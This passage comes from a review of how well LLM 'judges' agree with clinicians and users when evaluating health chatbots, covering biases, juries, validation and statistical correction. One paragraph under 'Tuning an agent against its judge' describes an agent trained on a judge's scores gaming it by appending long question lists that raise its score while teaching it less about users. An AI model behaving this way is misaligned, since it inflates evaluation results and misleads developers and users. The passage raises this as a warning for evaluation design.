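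Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing list of conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia. Both reasons could be valid, so a mismatch does not prove that the judge was wrong. But a developer who fixed only what the judge flagged would leave the clinician's concern unaddressed. The strongest of the three models was GPT-5 Mini, and newer models may do better.

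DeLucia and colleagues also tested models on a second set of answers, from HealthBench, for which GPT-4.1 had already labeled which of the physicians' criteria each answer met. The AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93, but they excluded these results because they mostly showed that the other models agreed with GPT-4.1. Other researchers should avoid using one model's labels to test another model as a judge.

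An automatic judge's scores can correlate well with experts' scores and still give developers little idea of what to improve. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, a panel of judges scored summaries for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.87 with experts' scores for the same quality and 0.85 with their scores for the other qualities, so the four scores effectively repeated one overall impression.

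### Predicting how the user felt

In the coaching study, Srinivas and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 155 transcripts. For each of the 19 items, the model received the transcript and a definition of what to rate, and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the ICCs between the three sets of ratings.

| Questionnaire | Judge and users | Coaches and users | Judge and coaches |
|---|---|---|---|
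| Usability | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Working alliance | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Motivational interviewing | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| Goal-setting | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The judge's ratings were closest to the users' on goal-setting, where much of the evidence is in the text. They poorly predicted whether users found the agent usable or felt that it shared their understanding of what should change. On motivational interviewing, the judge's ratings matched the users' no worse than the coaches' did, but neither matched closely.

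The coaches' figures use the average rating of three coaches. With the reliabilities assumed earlier (0.43 for one coach, 0.69 for three), an agreement of 0.5 with users would fall to about 0.39 for a single coach. That is still about twice the automatic judge's figure for usability and working alliance, but close to its figure for goal-setting.

A newer judge may do better, and developers could train one on past users' ratings. But like a physician rater, it would still have only the transcript, so it could not determine whether the advice fits around the man's shifts.

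### When judges agree only with each other

Many researchers combine several automatic judges into a panel, or jury, and some treat disagreement among the judges as a sign that the rubric is unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether fixing the unclear parts brings the judges' scores closer to human ratings. They had five judges from three companies score the same items. They then had a language model rewrite the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most, without showing it any human ratings.

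On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts raised the judges' agreement with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.069. Rewriting the same number of other parts barely raised it, so choosing the disputed ones mattered. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On HealthBench, the rewriting had no significant effect on either kind of agreement.

Automatic judges can share an interpretation that people do not. In the Rwandan study, the average kappa was 0.53 between two judges, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician. Judges therefore need to be checked against people even when their agreement with each other is high.

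Shared errors also limit what a jury can achieve. Williams and colleagues' best jury was equivalent to the clinicians on five criteria, one more than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 83 items that one judge confidently got wrong. The median answer of three judges from other companies was the same wrong answer in 82 of them.

Juries of automatic judges help more when their members make different mistakes. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of ten judges decided whether important facts appeared in clinical summaries. Its kappa with the majority view of seven physicians was 0.81, well above any single judge's and above a single physician's 0.67. The voting rule also matters. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, accepting a reply if at least two of four judges approved it gave a kappa of 0.30 with the stricter clinician.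 Requiring all four to approve gave 0.56, about the same as the best single judge's 0.55.

### Order, length and familiar style

The order of two texts can change which one an automatic judge chooses. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), six models compared pairs of German hospital discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model. Swapping the order reversed the judges' choices in 17% to 34% of pairs. Researchers can present every pair in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, as in *MeditronFO* (2026).

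Some automatic judges also rate longer answers higher. In the Rwandan study, an increase in length of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 3.38 for Gemini and 2.57 for Claude, compared with 1.20 for both GPT-5 and the clinicians. Longer answers may sometimes be better, which could explain the clinicians' slight preference for them but would not explain the much larger effect for Gemini. This matters particularly for consumer agents because the caregivers' most common complaint about chatbot answers was that they were too long.

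The evidence on whether judges favour their own style is mixed. Gemini had 1.66 times the odds of giving a higher rating to answers from its own model family, and GPT-5 had 1.23 times the odds. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference of this kind among three leading models. However, in the audit by Pakull and colleagues, all six judges favoured the model-written summaries over the human ones when their choices changed with the order of the summaries. Using a judge from another company may not solve the problem, because *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that later research links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge.

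The five coaching agents and their judge were all Gemini models, so a general preference for Gemini's style would not have favoured one agent over another. However, Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that a judge will give high marks to errors that its own model family tends to miss. If neither the agent nor the judge connects decongestants with poor sleep, the judge will not mark the advice down for missing the link.

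### Tuning an agent against its judge

These biases do more damage when developers use a judge to improve an agent. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of an agent's instructions, and the judge's biases shift each version's score up or down, with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the highest-scoring version will score about 3.7 points above its true level. Testing it on new conversations with the same judge will not reveal the error, because the same biases will inflate the new scores too.

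Training an agent directly on a judge's scores is even riskier, because each round can push the agent further towards whatever the judge rewards. An agent that earns points for asking about medicines might learn to end every reply with a long list of questions. Users tend to overlook questions in long replies, so the agent could score higher while learning less about its users.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some conversations and a second judge out of tuning, and by having people rate the final version. The judge should also not be one of the models being compared. In *AI Consilium*, gpt-oss-120b both judged the reports and competed against seven other models, and its final reports ranked second. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own reports.

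### The case for automatic judges

The most obvious argument for automatic judges is their low cost. Williams and colleagues paid $9.17 for a human evaluation of one response, about 75 times what the most expensive automatic judge cost. Han and Kim spent about $237 on evaluation in a study with almost 130,000 requests to judges. At such prices, a developer can test every small change to an agent, which would be impractical with physicians.

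Judges are also consistent. When the judges in the Rwandan study rated all the answers again, their average kappa with their own earlier ratings was 0.90. Physicians get tired and disagree with each other, so perfect agreement with them is not a reasonable standard for a judge. Human raters have biases too. The clinicians in Rwanda favoured answers by other clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured answers from its own model family.

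Judges can also reproduce conclusions that took a lot of human work. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores and applied it to five published studies of medical AI. It reproduced the main findings of all five without new human ratings.

These are good reasons to use judges, especially for checkable criteria. But a judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other is not necessarily interchangeable with one. If a physician tends to miss a certain kind of problem, this affects only the conversations that physician reads, and adding other physicians dilutes the effect. A judge scores every conversation in the study and, because it is consistent, will repeat the same mistake throughout.

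Automatic judges' agreement with experts can also look acceptable even when replacing the experts would change the decisions. When Pakull and colleagues replaced the expert panel with automatic judges, the preferred summary changed in 41.7% of comparisons, and the judges missed 10.2% of clinical errors. The study used German hospital documents and freely downloadable models, so other judges may do better. Researchers can run the same check on their own data.

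### A workable division of labour

The evidence supports giving judges a different role in each task.

| What the study needs to know | What the judge does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent met a specific criterion | Scores every conversation, if it has passed validation on that criterion | Experts write the criteria, check a random sample and review safety alarms |
| How good the conversation was overall | Helps developers compare early versions | Experts rate the versions that might be released |
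| How the user felt | Looks for visible signs of trouble, such as repeated requests | Users rate their own conversations |

#### Validate each criterion separately

Bokov and colleagues had physicians score 110 cases, then used 80 to improve the judge's instructions for each criterion and 30 to test them. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's average error on the test cases fell from 0.89 to 0.50 for the quality of the management plan. It stayed at 1.67 for the final conclusion and rose slightly for safety, from 1.00 to 1.07. Averaging across the criteria would have hidden these differences. Given results like these, physicians should keep rating safety and the final conclusion themselves.

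A judge that fails validation may improve with training. Buckley and colleagues raised their model's agreement with physicians from 46% to 61% by training it on 93 physician-scored answers to just two of the "landmark" cases. Adding five scored examples to the prompt was less dependable, and on one task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. The judge can also learn the physicians' leniency from training, so the quality of the labels matters more than usual.

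#### Sample conversations for human review

Experts should review a random sample of all conversations, including those the judge passed. If they read only the conversations it flagged, they won't find the problems it missed. They should also read every conversation with a possible safety problem, but use only the random sample to estimate how often problems occur.

#### Correct the scores with human labels

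The random sample also allows researchers to correct the judge's scores. Suppose a judge finds that an agent asked about medicines in 88% of 1,000 conversations. Physicians and the judge then both check another 200, chosen at random from the same source. The judge finds that the agent asked in 87% of these, and the physicians in 79%, so the judge's figure is eight percentage points too high. Subtracting those eight points from the original 88% gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

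The precision of this estimate depends on how often the judge agrees with the physicians. With the physicians' 200 labels alone, the margin of error would be 5.6 percentage points either way. Adding the judge's 1,000 scores would reduce it only slightly, to about 5.1, if the judge disagreed with the physicians on 24 of the 200 conversations. If it disagreed on only six, the margin would fall to about 3.4.

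Comparisons between agents need a sample from each one, because a judge may be more lenient towards one agent than another. Even a judge with the same error rates for every agent can understate a real difference. With the error rates that Ren found for gpt-oss-120b, a true gap of ten percentage points would appear as only about five.

Correcting an automatic judge requires a large enough sample of sound labels. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury was consistently stricter than panels of experts, so the researchers adjusted it using 300 of the panels' scores. Ren tried a much weaker correction when measuring how often answers contained claims that the source documents did not support. One model had checked about 3,000 answers from each system, and GPT-5 rechecked 50 of those it had passed. The correction raised one system's estimated error rate from 0.97%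 to 96.0%. GPT-5 had counted sound medical detail as an error if it was missing from three short passages, so the system with the longest answers looked worst. A larger sample would have reduced the noise but not this bias, which could only be fixed with better labels. Ren reported the corrected figures but did not rely on them.

#### Check again after every change

Changing the judge can change the results even if the agent stays the same. The same answers to the "landmark" cases scored an average of 74% with Gemini as the judge, 59% with GPT-5 and 57% with Claude. Researchers should therefore keep a fixed set of conversations with human labels and rerun the judge on them whenever its model or prompt changes.

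A new version of the agent needs fresh human labels, because it may make mistakes that the judge has not been tested on. A new language or group of users also needs fresh labels. In the Rwandan study, most of the judges matched clinicians less closely in Kinyarwanda than in English. MedGemma was more lenient in Kinyarwanda, and GPT-5 was harsher.
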